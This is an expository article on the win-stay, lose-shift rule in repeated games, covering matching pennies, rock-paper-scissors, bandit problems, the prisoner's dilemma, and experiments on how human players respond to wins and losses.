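# How people respond to wins and losses in repeated games: win-stay, lose-shift and the prediction of human play

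## The games, and how staying and shifting are measured

Under the win-stay, lose-shift rule, a player repeats a move that has just won and changes to a different one after a loss. The rule began as a way of choosing between gambles with unknown odds. Psychologists, economists and biologists have since used it to describe how people and animals behave in repeated games, where players face the same choice for many rounds. A player who follows the rule is predictable, so an opponent in a competitive game can exploit them. Much of the evidence on whether people follow it comes from two simple games, matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors.

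### The two games and their equilibria

In matching pennies, two players each hide a coin showing heads or tails and then reveal the coins together. The matcher wins if the two sides agree, and the mismatcher wins if they differ. The loser pays the winner one point, so the game is zero-sum: whatever one player gains, the other loses. The matcher's payoffs are these:

| | Mismatcher shows heads | Mismatcher shows tails |
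|---|---|---|
| Matcher shows heads | +1 | −1 |
| Matcher shows tails | −1 | +1 |

Edgar Allan Poe described a version with marbles in "The Purloined Letter", where a schoolboy wins every marble in the school by guessing whether another boy's closed hand holds an even or an odd number. In *Edgar Allan Poe's riddle*, Eliaz and Rubinstein (2011) had pairs of students play 24 rounds of the game, calling the matcher the "guesser" and the mismatcher the "misleader".

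Suppose the mismatcher shows heads with probability q. A matcher who plays heads then earns q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1 points a round on average, and one who plays tails earns 1 − 2q. At q = 0.6, for example, heads earns the matcher 0.2 points a round. Both choices earn zero only at q = 1/2, and the same argument gives 1/2 for the matcher. This pair of random strategies is the game's mixed equilibrium, meaning that neither player gains by departing from it. Tian, Li and colleagues (2019) point out in *Beating humans in a penny-matching game by leveraging cognitive hierarchy theory* that the expected result is a draw if even one player chooses heads and tails with equal probability. Equilibrium play therefore protects a player from losing on average but earns nothing by itself. Against an opponent who plays this way, a player also loses nothing on average by following win-stay, lose-shift or any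 other habit.

Rock-paper-scissors has three moves. Rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper, paper beats rock, and two identical moves draw. Zhou (2016), in *The Rock-Paper-Scissors Game*, awards a points for a win (with a greater than 1), one for a draw and none for a loss. If the opponent plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities r, p and s, the expected payoffs are

- rock: r + a·s
- paper: p + a·r
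- scissors: s + a·p

If a = 2 and the opponent plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, rock earns 1.00 a round on average, paper 1.25 and scissors 0.75, so paper is the best reply. If the opponent plays each move with probability 1/3, all three replies earn (1 + a)/3, which is 1.00 here, so no reply can exploit the opponent. Zhou shows that these probabilities are the only equilibrium.

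In standard rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is to play each move a third of the time, because all three wins are worth the same. Zhang, Moisan and Gonzalez (2021), in *Rock-Paper-Scissors Play*, gave the winner 4 points and the loser 0 when rock beat scissors, 3 and 1 for the other wins, and 2 each for a draw. This moves the equilibrium to 1/4 rock, 1/2 paper and 1/4 scissors, but their players stayed closer to equal thirds. Choice frequencies in the standard game can't distinguish a player who has worked out the equilibrium from one who merely spreads choices evenly, because both produce the same frequencies.

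A player who uses every move equally often can still be exploited. *Formalizing Opponent Modeling with the Rock, Paper, Scissors Game* (2021) gives the example of a player who repeatedly plays rock, then paper, then scissors. Each move turns up a third of the time, but an opponent who notices the cycle can win every round. *Lose-Shift Responding in Humans Is Promoted by Increased Cognitive Load* makes the same point about strictly alternating between heads and tails in matching pennies. Equilibrium play requires choosing each move with the right probability and independently of all earlier rounds. Win-stay, lose-shift meets the first condition but not the second, so researchers look for it in how each choice depends on the previous round.

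### Counting stays and shifts

A player can shift in only one way when a game has two moves, but in two ways when it has three. Dyson (2019), in *Behavioural Isomorphism, Cognitive Economy and Recursive Thought in Non-Transitive Game Strategy*, calls these two ways upgrading and downgrading. A player upgrades by changing to the move that beats their own previous move, such as from rock to paper, and downgrades by changing to the move that their previous move beats, such as from rock to scissors.

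The following twelve rounds of rock-paper-scissors are invented. The last column compares the player's next move with the present one.

| Round | Player | Opponent | Result | What the player does next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rock | scissors | win | stay |
| 2 | rock | paper | loss | downgrade |
| 3 | scissors | scissors | draw | upgrade |
| 4 | rock | scissors | win | stay |
| 5 | rock | rock | draw | upgrade |
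| 6 | paper | scissors | loss | downgrade |
| 7 | rock | paper | loss | upgrade |
| 8 | paper | rock | win | upgrade |
| 9 | scissors | rock | loss | stay |
| 10 | scissors | paper | win | stay |
| 11 | scissors | scissors | draw | stay |
| 12 | scissors | rock | loss | – |

Twelve rounds give eleven transitions, because nothing follows the last round. Dyson, Wilbiks and colleagues (2016), in *Negative outcomes evoke cyclic irrational decisions in Rock, Paper, Scissors*, lost three of 225 rounds in this way, one for each block of play. The next step is to sort the transitions by the result that preceded them and divide within each row:

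| After a | Transitions | Stay | Upgrade | Downgrade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| win | 4 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| loss | 4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 2/4 |
| draw | 3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 |

These are conditional probabilities, so the 3/4 is the probability of staying given a win. *Social cycling and conditional responses in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game* (2014) uses a letter for the result and a subscript for the change, so W₀ is the probability of staying after a win and L₀ the probability of staying after a loss. The three probabilities after each result add up to one, so only six of the nine are free.

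The outcome dependence is the difference W₀ − L₀, which here is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.50. A player who always follows win-stay, lose-shift scores 1, one who ignores results scores 0, and one who always shifts after winning and stays after losing scores −1.

The win-stay, lose-shift rule covers only wins and losses, so researchers have to decide how to treat draws. *Winning Without Observing Payoffs* (2024) treats two versions of the rule separately, one where the player stays after a draw, as after a win, and one where the player shifts, as after a loss. An experimenter who counts draws as losses will get a different "lose-shift" rate from one who excludes them.

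### What chance gives

A player who chooses each move at random with equal odds repeats the previous move half the time in matching pennies and a third of the time in rock-paper-scissors. The chance rate of shifting is therefore 50% in matching pennies and 67% in rock-paper-scissors. Someone who shifts after 67% of losses in rock-paper-scissors is shifting only as often as chance predicts. A shift rate of 60% after losses is above chance in matching pennies but below it in rock-paper-scissors.

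A general tendency to repeat moves is separate from a response to wins and losses. A rock-paper-scissors player who repeats 45% of moves after wins, losses and draws alike has an outcome dependence of zero, but looks like a win-stay player if only the moves after wins are checked, because 45% is above chance. Real data mix the two tendencies. Eliaz and Rubinstein's guessers repeated 60.7% of their moves after a success and 52.6% after a failure, an outcome dependence of about 8 percentage points. They shifted after only 47.4% of failures, which is less than chance, so they leaned towards win-stay, lose-shift only relative to their own habit of repeating. The misleaders leaned the other way, repeating 51.8% of their moves after a success and 57.7% after a failure.

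A preference for one move can also look like outcome dependence. Suppose a player ignores results and picks rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, against an opponent who always plays scissors. The player wins only with rock, and repeats it 50% of the time. The player loses only with paper, and repeats it 25% of the time. The measured outcome dependence is therefore 25 percentage points. This distortion disappears against a random opponent, because all three moves then have the same chances of winning and losing.

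Small samples can also mislead. In the invented sequence the player stayed after three of four wins, and someone choosing each move with equal probability would stay at least that often one time in nine. Even 100 rounds contain only about 33 losses, so a player whose true shift rate is 67% could show a rate anywhere from roughly 50% to 83%. Zhang and colleagues ran a chi-square test on each of 90 people who had played 100 rounds, to check whether the mix of stays, upgrades and downgrades varied with the preceding result by more than chance would explain. They found such a difference for 36 people. The other 54 may have ignored results, or may have responded too weakly for the test to detect it in 100 rounds. A positive result also doesn't show that a player follows win-stay, lose-shift, because a player who does the reverse would test positive just as clearly.

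Averages over a whole game can also hide a rule that a player follows only part of the time. A player who follows win-stay, lose-shift for fifty rounds and its opposite for the next fifty may end up near chance on every measure described so far. In *Deviation from Nash mixed equilibrium in repeated rock–scissors–paper reflect individual traits*, Arai, Jacob and colleagues (2025) found that most whole-game averages were close to 1/3. They then counted responses in a sliding window of three successive wins, three losses or three draws. Short windows produce some runs by chance, so they also applied the procedure to equilibrium play as a check.

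The last measure, *information gain*, summarizes the whole table in one number. It is based on the entropy of a set of probabilities, −Σ p·log₂ p, which measures in bits how uncertain the next choice is. Entropy is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, when the three choices are equally likely, and zero when the choice is certain. Information gain is 1.58 minus the average entropy across the rows. The player who repeats 45% of moves regardless, and splits the rest evenly, has a gain of about 0.04 bits, all of it due to the tendency to repeat. For this reason, *Formalizing Opponent Modeling with the Rock, Paper, Scissors Game* subtracts the gain from simpler regularities before crediting any to a more complex one.

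The entropy of a player's choices, in bits, does not determine how many points an opponent can win from them. If a player chooses rock 60% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 10%, an opponent who always plays paper wins 60% of rounds and loses 10%, an average of 0.5 net wins a round. If the player instead chooses paper 10% of the time and scissors 30%, the entropy is the same and paper is still the best reply, but it earns 0.3 net wins a round.

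### The same moves from habit or from reasoning

These measures describe what a player does after a result, but they can't show whether the result caused it. In matching pennies, for example, win-stay, lose-shift always gives the same move as the best reply to the opponent's last move, for both players. A matcher who expects the opponent to repeat that move does best to copy it. This means staying after a win, when the coins agreed, and shifting after a loss, when they differed. The mismatcher's best reply is the opposite of the opponent's last move, which also means staying after a win and shifting after a loss.

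The equivalence extends to more elaborate reasoning. In the level-k scheme, a player of level k assumes that the opponent reasons at level k − 1 and plays the best reply. Tian and colleagues start the ladder at level 0 with the player who expects a repeat. For the matcher, the levels come out as follows:

| Level | Matcher's next move | After a win | After a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | opponent's last move | stay | shift |
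| 1 | opposite of own last move | shift | shift |
| 2 | opposite of opponent's last move | shift | stay |
| 3 | own last move | stay | stay |

Level 4 makes the same choices as level 0, and the cycle repeats. A matcher who stays after a win could be at level 0 or level 3, and one who shifts after a loss could be at level 0 or level 1. Even a long, perfect record of win-stay, lose-shift fits a player acting out of habit and a player reasoning at level 4 equally well.

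Rock-paper-scissors has its own version, which Dyson sets out case by case. If the opponent played rock, the move that beats it is paper. A player who had just won with paper gets there by staying, one who had lost with scissors by downgrading, and one who had drawn with rock by upgrading. The other two simple replies to the opponent's last move translate in the same way:

| Reply to the opponent's last move | After a win | After a loss | After a draw |
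|---|---|---|---|
| Play what beats it | stay | downgrade | upgrade |
| Copy it | downgrade | upgrade | stay |
| Play what it beats | upgrade | stay | downgrade |

In the invented sequence, seven of the eleven next moves beat the opponent's previous move: the three stays after wins, the two downgrades after losses and the two upgrades after draws. The trouble arises because any two of the player's move, the opponent's move and the result determine the third, so a rule about results can always be rewritten as a rule about the opponent.

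The direction of a shift gives some evidence of how a player chooses. Plain win-stay, lose-shift does not favor either of the two possible shifts after a loss, whereas a player who always beats the opponent's last move must downgrade. If players upgraded and downgraded equally often after losses, that would be evidence against their trying to beat the opponent's last move. More downgrades than upgrades would be consistent with that strategy, but equally consistent with a habit of downgrading after losses.

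Dyson considers whether one description is mentally easier to use. Beating the opponent's last move takes three instructions, one for each move the opponent might have made, while the result-based rule takes nine, one for each combination of own move and result. But the result-based rule also has three instructions if it is written as "stay after a win, downgrade after a loss, upgrade after a draw". The remaining reason to think it harder is that the player must remember both their last move and its result. Subtracting simpler regularities doesn't show what the player was thinking either, because it assigns the shared part of the pattern to the simpler description by convention.

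Dyson proposes using the overlap to test how people's beliefs about an opponent affect their play. An experimenter could run the same computer program in two blocks, telling people in one that it responds to their last selection and in the other that it responds to its own last selection and result. The program would behave identically in both blocks, so a consistent difference in how people played would have to come from what they believed about their opponent.

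## When repeating a win and changing after a loss pays in theory

How well win-stay, lose-shift performs depends on where the wins come from. If one move has better odds than another, a win suggests that the player is already using the better move. If the wins depend on another player who also reacts to past rounds, staying or shifting changes what that player does next. This can help both sides in a game of cooperation, but a predictable player loses points in a competitive one.

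### Two coins with unknown odds

Robbins (1952), in *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments*, imagined a person who has two coins of unknown bias and receives a dollar for every head. The person chooses a coin before each toss and tries to get as many heads as possible. Robbins gave a simple rule as an example: choose the first coin at random, then keep the same coin after a head and switch after a tail. Statisticians now call such choices bandit problems, after the slot machine or "one-armed bandit". A National Academy of Sciences memoir (2024) lists them among the research areas Robbins created.

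Let p₁ and p₂ be the two coins' chances of a head, and let q₁ = 1 − p₁ and q₂ = 1 − p₂ be their chances of a tail. The person leaves coin 1 only after a tail, so a stretch of tosses with coin 1 lasts 1/q₁ tosses on average, and a stretch with coin 2 lasts 1/q₂. The stretches alternate, so coin 1 gets a share q₂/(q₁ + q₂) of all tosses and coin 2 gets q₁/(q₁ + q₂). Multiplying each share by that coin's chance of a head gives

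long-run success rate = (p₁q₂ + p₂q₁)/(q₁ + q₂)

Suppose p₁ = 0.7 and p₂ = 0.4. Stretches with the better coin last 3.3 tosses on average and stretches with the worse one 1.7, so the better coin gets two thirds of the tosses. The long-run success rate is (0.42 + 0.12)/0.9 = 0.60, compared with 0.55 for choosing a coin at random each time and 0.70 for always tossing the better coin. By Robbins's formula, the chance of a head is 0.55 on the first toss, 0.595 on the second and 0.5995 on the third. Almost all of the gain over random choice comes by the second toss, and the chance of a head never rises above 0.60.

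The gain over random choice equals d²/(1 − m), where m is the average of the two success rates and d is half the difference between them. In the example this is 0.15²/0.45 = 0.05. The gain is zero when the coins are equally good and positive otherwise. For a given difference between the coins, it grows with their average success rate. It is 0.09 with rates of 0.9 and 0.6, but 0.03 with rates of 0.4 and 0.1. When both coins usually fail, the person switches after most tosses and so spends nearly as much time on the worse coin as on the better one.

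Robbins also worked out how much a person can lose by not knowing which coin is better. Under win-stay, lose-shift, the long-run loss is at most 17.2 cents a toss, reached when one coin never lands heads and the other lands heads 58.6% of the time. Picking one coin at random and sticking to it can cost an average of 50 cents a toss, when one coin always lands heads and the other never does.

A person who remembers more than the last toss can do better still. Robbins described a rule whose average loss shrinks towards zero. The person tosses whichever coin has the higher average so far, except in a few rounds set aside in advance for each coin. They might toss coin A in rounds 1, 10, 100 and so on, and coin B in rounds 2, 20, 200 and so on. These rounds become so rare that they add almost nothing to the average loss, but they never stop, so an unlucky start can't rule out the better coin for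 good.

Later work supports the "win-stay" half of the rule more than the "lose-shift" half. In *A Bernoulli Two-armed Bandit*, Berry proved that if the best current choice succeeds, it remains the best choice on the next trial. The proof assumes a person who wants the most successes from a fixed number of trials and whose prior beliefs about the two options are independent. A failure does not always make switching the better choice. Someone who has seen 90 heads in 100 tosses of one coin and 10 in 100 of the other has no good reason to switch after a single tail. Even for people with limited memories, Smith and Pyke (1965), in *The Robbins-Isbell Two-Armed-Bandit Problem with Finite Memory*, found rules that are uniformly better than those Robbins and Isbell had proposed.

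The same arithmetic applies to matching pennies when the opponent's odds are fixed. If the mismatcher plays heads 60% of the time regardless of earlier rounds, the matcher wins 60% of the time with heads and 40% with tails. Win-stay, lose-shift then wins 52% of rounds, compared with 60% for always playing heads.

### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. The payoffs have standard letters: R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, T for defecting against a cooperator and S for cooperating against a defector. The game is a dilemma when T > R > P > S. With the common values of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the payoffs are these, with the row player's points first:

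| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Player defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns more in a single round whatever the other player does, but two defectors earn 1 point each when they could have earned 3 by cooperating. If the same players meet repeatedly, cooperation can earn more than defection because each player can respond to what the other did. The usual definition of the repeated game also requires R to exceed (T + S)/2, here 2.5, so that two players earn more by cooperating every round than by taking turns exploiting each other.

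A round has no winner in the way a round of matching pennies does, so the rule needs another definition of a win. Players following win-stay, lose-shift have an *aspiration level*, the lowest payoff that satisfies them. In *The efficiency of adapting aspiration levels*, Posch, Pichler and Sigmund (1999) state the rule as repeating a move if and only if its payoff was at least this level. In the standard version, the level lies between P and R, so 5 and 3 count as wins and 1 and 0 as losses.

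A memory-one strategy for this game consists of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible result of the previous round. The results are listed in the order CC, CD, DC, DD, where C is cooperation, D is defection, and the player's own move comes first. Win-stay, lose-shift is (1, 0, 0, 1). The player repeats the previous move after earning 3 (CC) or 5 (DC) and changes it after earning 0 (CD) or 1 (DD). *The Evolution of Extortion* (2012) describes this as cooperating exactly when both players made the same move in the previous round.

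The strategy's best-known rival is tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move and has the code (1, 0, 1, 0). Anatol Rapoport submitted it to two computer tournaments organized by the political scientist Robert Axelrod, and it won both, against 13 other entries in the first and 62 in the second. Nowak and Sigmund (1993), in *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat*, later simulated the evolution, through mutation and selection, of many strategies that cooperate with various probabilities. Win-stay, lose-shift, which they called Pavlov, was unexpectedly successful. They attributed this to its ability to correct occasional mistakes and exploit players who always cooperate, both advantages over tit-for-tat.

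To see how the correction works, suppose that two players, A and B, both follow win-stay, lose-shift and that A defects by mistake in round 2:

| Round | A | B | Points for A, B | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cooperates | cooperates | 3, 3 | both stay |
| 2 | defects by mistake | cooperates | 5, 0 | A stays, B shifts |
| 3 | defects | defects | 1, 1 | both shift |
| 4 | cooperates | cooperates | 3, 3 | both stay |

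The pair earns 7 points in rounds 2 and 3 instead of 12, and then cooperates again. If each player makes a mistake on one move in a thousand, the pair makes about two mistakes per thousand rounds and loses 5 points each time, which lowers each player's average from 3 to 2.995 points a round. Two tit-for-tat players would instead take turns defecting after A's mistake, starting with B, until someone made another mistake. Over a very long game with occasional mistakes, all four outcomes become equally common and each player averages 2.25 points a round.

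A win-stay, lose-shift player who defects by mistake against an unconditional cooperator earns 5 points and so keeps defecting. The next mistake by either player restores cooperation, and the one after that ends it again. Over a long game, the win-stay, lose-shift player averages 4 points per round and the cooperator 1.5. In an evolving population of tit-for-tat players, unconditional cooperators earn as much as the others without mistakes, so they can become common by chance, and defectors can then take over by exploiting them. Unconditional cooperators can't spread this way among win-stay, lose-shift players because they earn less.

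The rule does badly against a permanent defector. The player cooperates and earns 0, shifts to defection and earns 1, treats that as another loss, and shifts back to cooperation. This cycle repeats, so the player averages 0.5 points a round and the defector averages 3. A tit-for-tat player earns 0 only in the first round and defects from then on.

With these payoffs, exploiting a win-stay, lose-shift player earns about as much as cooperating with one. *Emergence and suppression of cooperation by action visibility in transparent games* gives the exact average payoffs when players make mistakes on one move in a thousand. Against a win-stay, lose-shift player, a permanent defector earns 2.999 points a round and another win-stay, lose-shift player earns 2.995. Against a permanent defector, another defector earns 1.003 and a win-stay, lose-shift player earns 0.504. Defectors therefore earn more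 in any mixture of the two types and spread until they take over the population.

### How large the benefit of cooperation must be

The outcome changes if cooperation is more valuable. In a simpler version of the game, a cooperator gives up c so that the other player gains b. Each player earns b − c if both cooperate and nothing if both defect. A player who always defects against a win-stay, lose-shift player gains b every second round, an average of b/2 per round. Two win-stay, lose-shift players each earn more than that if b − c is greater than b/2, or equivalently if b is more than twice c.

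Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2007), in *Tit-for-tat or win-stay, lose-shift?*, studied this threshold in a population of fixed size. At each step one individual reproduces, and its offspring replaces a random member of the population. Individuals who earn more are more likely to reproduce. The offspring usually plays like its parent but occasionally mutates to another strategy. They calculated which strategy prevails in the long run when the population is large, mutations are rare and players sometimes make mistakes.

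When the only strategies are permanent defection and win-stay, lose-shift, and a player is equally likely to meet either, win-stay, lose-shift earns more on average only if b/c is above 3, so a ratio above 2 is not enough. A win-stay, lose-shift player averages b − c against its own type and −c/2 against a defector, while a defector averages b/2 against win-stay, lose-shift and zero against another defector. Imhof and colleagues found the same threshold when payoffs have a weak effect on reproduction, and a threshold of about 3.6 when the effect is strong.

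Adding tit-for-tat lowers the threshold to 2, although tit-for-tat itself doesn't prevail. It can quickly invade a population of defectors, which win-stay, lose-shift can't do unaided, and win-stay, lose-shift can then replace it. The following shares come from the calculations by Imhof and colleagues for 10,000 individuals and a cost of 1:

| Benefit | Always cooperate | Always defect | Tit-for-tat | Win-stay, lose-shift |
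|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.1% | 97.4% | 1.8% | 0.8% |
| 2.0 | 0.1% | 92.0% | 1.8% | 6.1% |
| 2.5 | 0.0% | 3.4% | 0.1% | 96.5% |
| 3.0 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% |

The result depends on which strategies the modeler includes. Imhof and colleagues also added a generous form of tit-for-tat that cooperates after one in ten of the other player's defections. At a benefit of 2, this strategy made up 67% of the population, permanent defectors 30% and win-stay, lose-shift 2%. At a benefit of 2.5, win-stay, lose-shift made up 94%. Many evolutionary studies leave out win-stay, lose-shift. *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* explains that they often consider only reactive strategies, such as tit-for-tat, in which a player responds only to the other's last move. Win-stay, lose-shift depends on both players' last moves.

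Win-stay, lose-shift has a smaller lead among all 16 memory-one strategies that use only probabilities of 0 and 1. *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* gives an example with a low cost of cooperation, in which win-stay, lose-shift has the largest share, at 26.0%, compared with 10.9% for permanent defection. Defectors can invade when the cost exceeds a critical value. Frequent mutation can also sustain cooperation where win-stay, lose-shift alone would fail. In the simulations of *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity* (2023), cooperation reached high levels even as the benefit-to-cost ratio, b/c, approached 1, because mutation kept a variety of strategies in the population.

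Recovery from mistakes also depends on both players moving at the same time. If they instead take turns, and each cooperates only if their own last move matched the other's, then after one mistaken defection their moves settle into a repeating pattern of two defections followed by one cooperation. *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* reports that in such a game two win-stay, lose-shift players earn 106.5 points each, hardly more than the 104.5 of two tit-for-tat players, while two unconditional cooperators earn 190.

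### Where the aspiration level comes from

All these results assume an aspiration level between the payoffs for mutual defection and mutual cooperation. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, two players with a level of 0.5 are satisfied with the 1 point each earns from mutual defection, so they keep defecting if a mistake leads them into it. Two players with a level of 4 treat both that 1 point and the 3 points from mutual cooperation as losses. Once they both cooperate, they alternate between mutual defection and mutual cooperation and average 2 points. A player with a level above 5 changes moves every round.

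Some researchers have therefore asked whether players could learn a suitable aspiration level from experience. Karandikar, Mookherjee and colleagues (1998) analyzed two players who adjust their aspirations according to the payoffs they receive, with occasional random disturbances. A player whose payoff falls short of the aspiration may switch moves, and the probability of switching depends on the size of the shortfall. If aspirations adjust slowly enough and disturbances are rare enough, both players eventually cooperate most of the time. But Posch and colleagues found that in two-move games in general, rules based only on a player's own payoff often fall short of an efficient outcome.

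Players can also judge their payoffs by comparing them with other people's. *Win Stay, Lose Shift or Imitation* (Posch, 2001) models a large population whose members play a new partner every round and change their move if they earned less in the previous round than the person they compare themselves with. Everyone eventually cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma if that person is the partner they are about to play, but everyone eventually defects if it is another member chosen at random. In the second case, if half the population cooperates at first, the share falls to 37.5% after one round and 30.9% after two.

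The difference comes from what happens to successful defectors. Suppose a player who has just earned 5 by exploiting someone meets a player who has just earned 3 from mutual cooperation. If they compare payoffs with each other, the cooperator switches to defection, and both earn only 1. If a player who earned 1 meets one who earned 3, the lower earner switches to cooperation, and both then earn 3. When players compare themselves with someone they aren't about to play, a defector's high payoff still leads others to defect, but the defector may go on to meet another cooperator. Posch also added permanent defectors to the population that compares payoffs with current partners, and some cooperation survived as long as these defectors made up less than half of the population.

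Under a rule related to win-stay, lose-shift, dissatisfied players copy a neighbor instead of switching moves. *Win-Stay-Lose-Learn Promotes Cooperation in the Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma Game* found almost complete cooperation in grid simulations when players had intermediate aspirations, but very high aspirations removed the benefit.

### The cost of the rule in zero-sum games

Suppose a person playing matching pennies stays after 55% of wins and shifts after 65% of losses. An opponent who knows these figures should predict a stay after each of the person's wins and a shift after each loss, and play to beat the predicted move. The predictions will be right after 55% of wins and 65% of losses.

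The opponent's overall success rate isn't simply the average of the two, because the person now loses more often than they win. Let v be the share of rounds that the opponent wins. The person has just won in a share 1 − v of rounds and has just lost in a share v, so

v = 0.55(1 − v) + 0.65v

This gives v = 0.55/0.90 = 0.611, so the opponent wins about 61% of rounds and, at one point a round, gains 22 points per hundred rounds. More generally, if the predictions are right with probability s after the person's wins and h after their losses, the opponent wins s/(1 + s − h) of rounds. A person who always follows win-stay, lose-shift has s = h = 1 and loses every round once the opponent starts predicting.

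Real habits can be weaker and can run in the opposite direction. In Eliaz and Rubinstein's experiment, both the guessers and the misleaders repeated their previous move more than half the time, after failures as well as after successes, so an opponent should always predict a repeat. If the players kept repeating at the same rates, this opponent would win 56% of rounds against the guessers and 55% against the misleaders. These figures treat each group as one average player, so an opponent who learned each individual's habits could do better. But a player who noticed the losses could change their habits, which would make the predictions less accurate.

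In rock-paper-scissors, the same two percentages give an opponent different gains. Staying after 55% of wins is well above the chance rate of one third. If the other 45% divides equally between upgrades and downgrades, an opponent who plays to beat a stay wins 55% of those rounds and loses 22.5%, for a net gain of 0.325 points a round. Shifting after 65% of losses is slightly below the chance rate of two thirds. If the person upgrades and downgrades equally often, the opponent's best reply is still to play to beat a stay, but it gains only 0.025 points a round. In matching pennies the corresponding gains are 0.10 after wins and 0.30 after losses, so the person loses more points by shifting after losses in that game and by staying after wins in rock-paper-scissors.

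How much people lose also depends on which move they shift to, so two people who shift equally often can lose very different amounts. Suppose that a person who has just lost with rock downgrades to scissors 65% of the time and otherwise stays with rock. The opponent can play rock, which beats scissors and draws with rock, for an average gain of 0.65 points a round. If the person upgrades to paper 65% of the time instead, the opponent's best reply is paper, which draws with paper and beats rock, for an average gain of 0.35. Scissors would gain slightly less, 0.30, because it beats paper but loses to rock.

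So far the opponent has known both the habit and the rules of the game. In *Winning Without Observing Payoffs*, Blum and Dutz show that an opponent who sees only the other player's moves can exploit win-stay, lose-shift without knowing which moves beat which or ever learning who won a round. The theorems cover symmetric zero-sum games with any number of moves, in which every move beats at least one other and loses to at least one other. The player using win-stay, lose-shift knows the rules and always shifts to the next move in a fixed order, which the opponent doesn't know at the start.

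The method works because each stay or shift reveals a result. If the player stays after draws, a shift always means that the player has just lost. Suppose the player begins with rock. The opponent can try rock and see no change, then try paper and see a shift to scissors. The opponent now knows that paper beats rock and that scissors comes after rock in the player's order. By continuing in this way, the opponent learns the whole order and what beats each move. After that, the player loses every round and always shifts to the next move in the order, which the opponent already knows how to beat.

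If the player shifts after draws, a shift could mean either a loss or a draw, so the opponent watches for repeated moves instead. The opponent keeps playing one move until the player repeats a move, which shows that the player's move beats the opponent's. *Winning Without Observing Payoffs* proves that, in a game with n moves, the opponent fails to win at most n² − n + 2 rounds if the player stays after draws, and at most 2n² − 2n + 1 if the player shifts. With three moves, these limits are 8 and 13 rounds, however long the game lasts. A player who always makes the best reply to the opponent's last move is even easier to beat, because the opponent wins every round after the first n + 1, which is the first four in rock-paper-scissors.

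The opponent does need to know what kind of player they face. A player who always makes the best reply to the opponent's last move and one who always makes the worst reply can produce identical moves in two games with opposite rules. An opponent who can't see payoffs can't tell these cases apart, and a move that wins in one game loses in the other. The opponent can more easily distinguish the two versions of win-stay, lose-shift by repeating one move until the player either matches it or settles on another, then creating a draw and checking whether the player stays.

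The proofs also require the player to follow the rule every time. A person who shifts after 65% of losses repeats a move after the other 35%, so a repeated move does not prove that the person won. Blum and Dutz leave such players to future work and note that it may be impossible to win even most rounds against some strategies that involve chance. Programs that play against people have to estimate such habits from a limited number of rounds.

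## Experiments against a computer that plays at random

When a computer picks rock, paper or scissors at random with equal odds, each move a player can make is equally likely to win, draw or lose, whatever happened in earlier rounds. The player therefore has no pattern to learn. If players repeat a move more often after some results than after others, the difference must come from the players themselves.

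Participants usually don't know that the computer plays at random. In most of the experiments below, the researchers told them only that the computer would play in a certain way, which would be revealed afterwards, and asked them to try to beat it. Participants therefore had a reason to look for patterns, and some apparent habits may be unsuccessful attempts to find one.

The computer's moves were also not fully independent. Dyson and colleagues had it play each move exactly 25 times, in random order, in every block of 75 rounds. For any move it made, the block's other 74 rounds contained 24 of the same move and 25 of each alternative, so it repeated itself 32.4% of the time instead of 33.3%. A player who always tried to beat the computer's last move would have lost one point per block on average. This tiny imbalance works against win-stay, lose-shift, so it can't explain why people would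 follow the rule.

Sundvall and Dyson (2022) point out in *Breaking the bonds of reinforcement* that any way of playing against an opponent that plays at random could be called rational. A "bias" in these experiments is therefore only a departure from equal odds.

### More shifting after losses

The 31 students in the experiment by Dyson and colleagues played 225 rounds for course credit, with no points or money at stake. After a win, they did not reliably favor staying, upgrading or downgrading. After a loss or a draw, they shifted more often than the 66.7% expected by chance. *Assessing behavioural profiles following neutral, positive and negative feedback* (Dahal, MacLellan and colleagues, 2022) gives the rates as 75.9% after losses and 70.6% after draws.

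The evidence on the direction of the shifts is weaker. After draws, players upgraded more often than they stayed. After losses, they downgraded somewhat more often than they upgraded, but the difference was not statistically reliable, although the paper's abstract presents it as a finding. Players who had just upgraded were more likely to upgrade again, and those who had just downgraded were more likely to repeat that too, but a stay had no clear effect on the next choice.

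Dyson and colleagues call some of these effects small. They suggest this is because the computer never took advantage of predictable play and because a win or loss had no consequence beyond a word on the screen.

Later experiments in which players earned points gave similar results. The table shows how often players shifted in the first experiment by Dahal and colleagues, in Dyson (2021), *Variability in competitive decision-making speed and quality against exploiting and exploitative opponents*, and in the part of Forder and Dyson (2016), *Behavioural and neural modulation of win-stay but not lose-shift strategies*, where players gained one point for a win and lost one for a loss.

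| Experiment | Players | After a win | After a draw | After a loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forder and Dyson | 36 | 64.1% | 72.0% | 77.7% |
| Dyson, 2021 | 36 | 63.3% | 70.7% | 77.2% |
| Dahal and colleagues | 40 | 64.4% | 70.7% | 76.2% |

The outcome dependence is between 12 and 14 percentage points in all three. Players shifted about 10 points more often than chance after losses, but only 2 or 3 points less often than chance after wins. Researchers have concluded from such figures that losses affect people more than wins do.

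That conclusion doesn't necessarily follow from the figures, because these players shifted more often than chance overall, in about 71% of rounds. Compared with their own average, they shifted about 6 or 7 percentage points less after wins and 6 points more after losses. A general preference for changing moves, combined with equally strong responses to wins and losses, would produce the same figures.

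Players did not consistently favour downgrading after losses. Across all payoff conditions in Forder and Dyson's experiment, they downgraded after 39.4% of losses and upgraded after 39.1%. In Dyson's 2021 experiment, the figures were 38.7% and 38.1%. This near-equal split is evidence against the idea that players were simply trying to beat the computer's last move, which would have required a downgrade after every loss.

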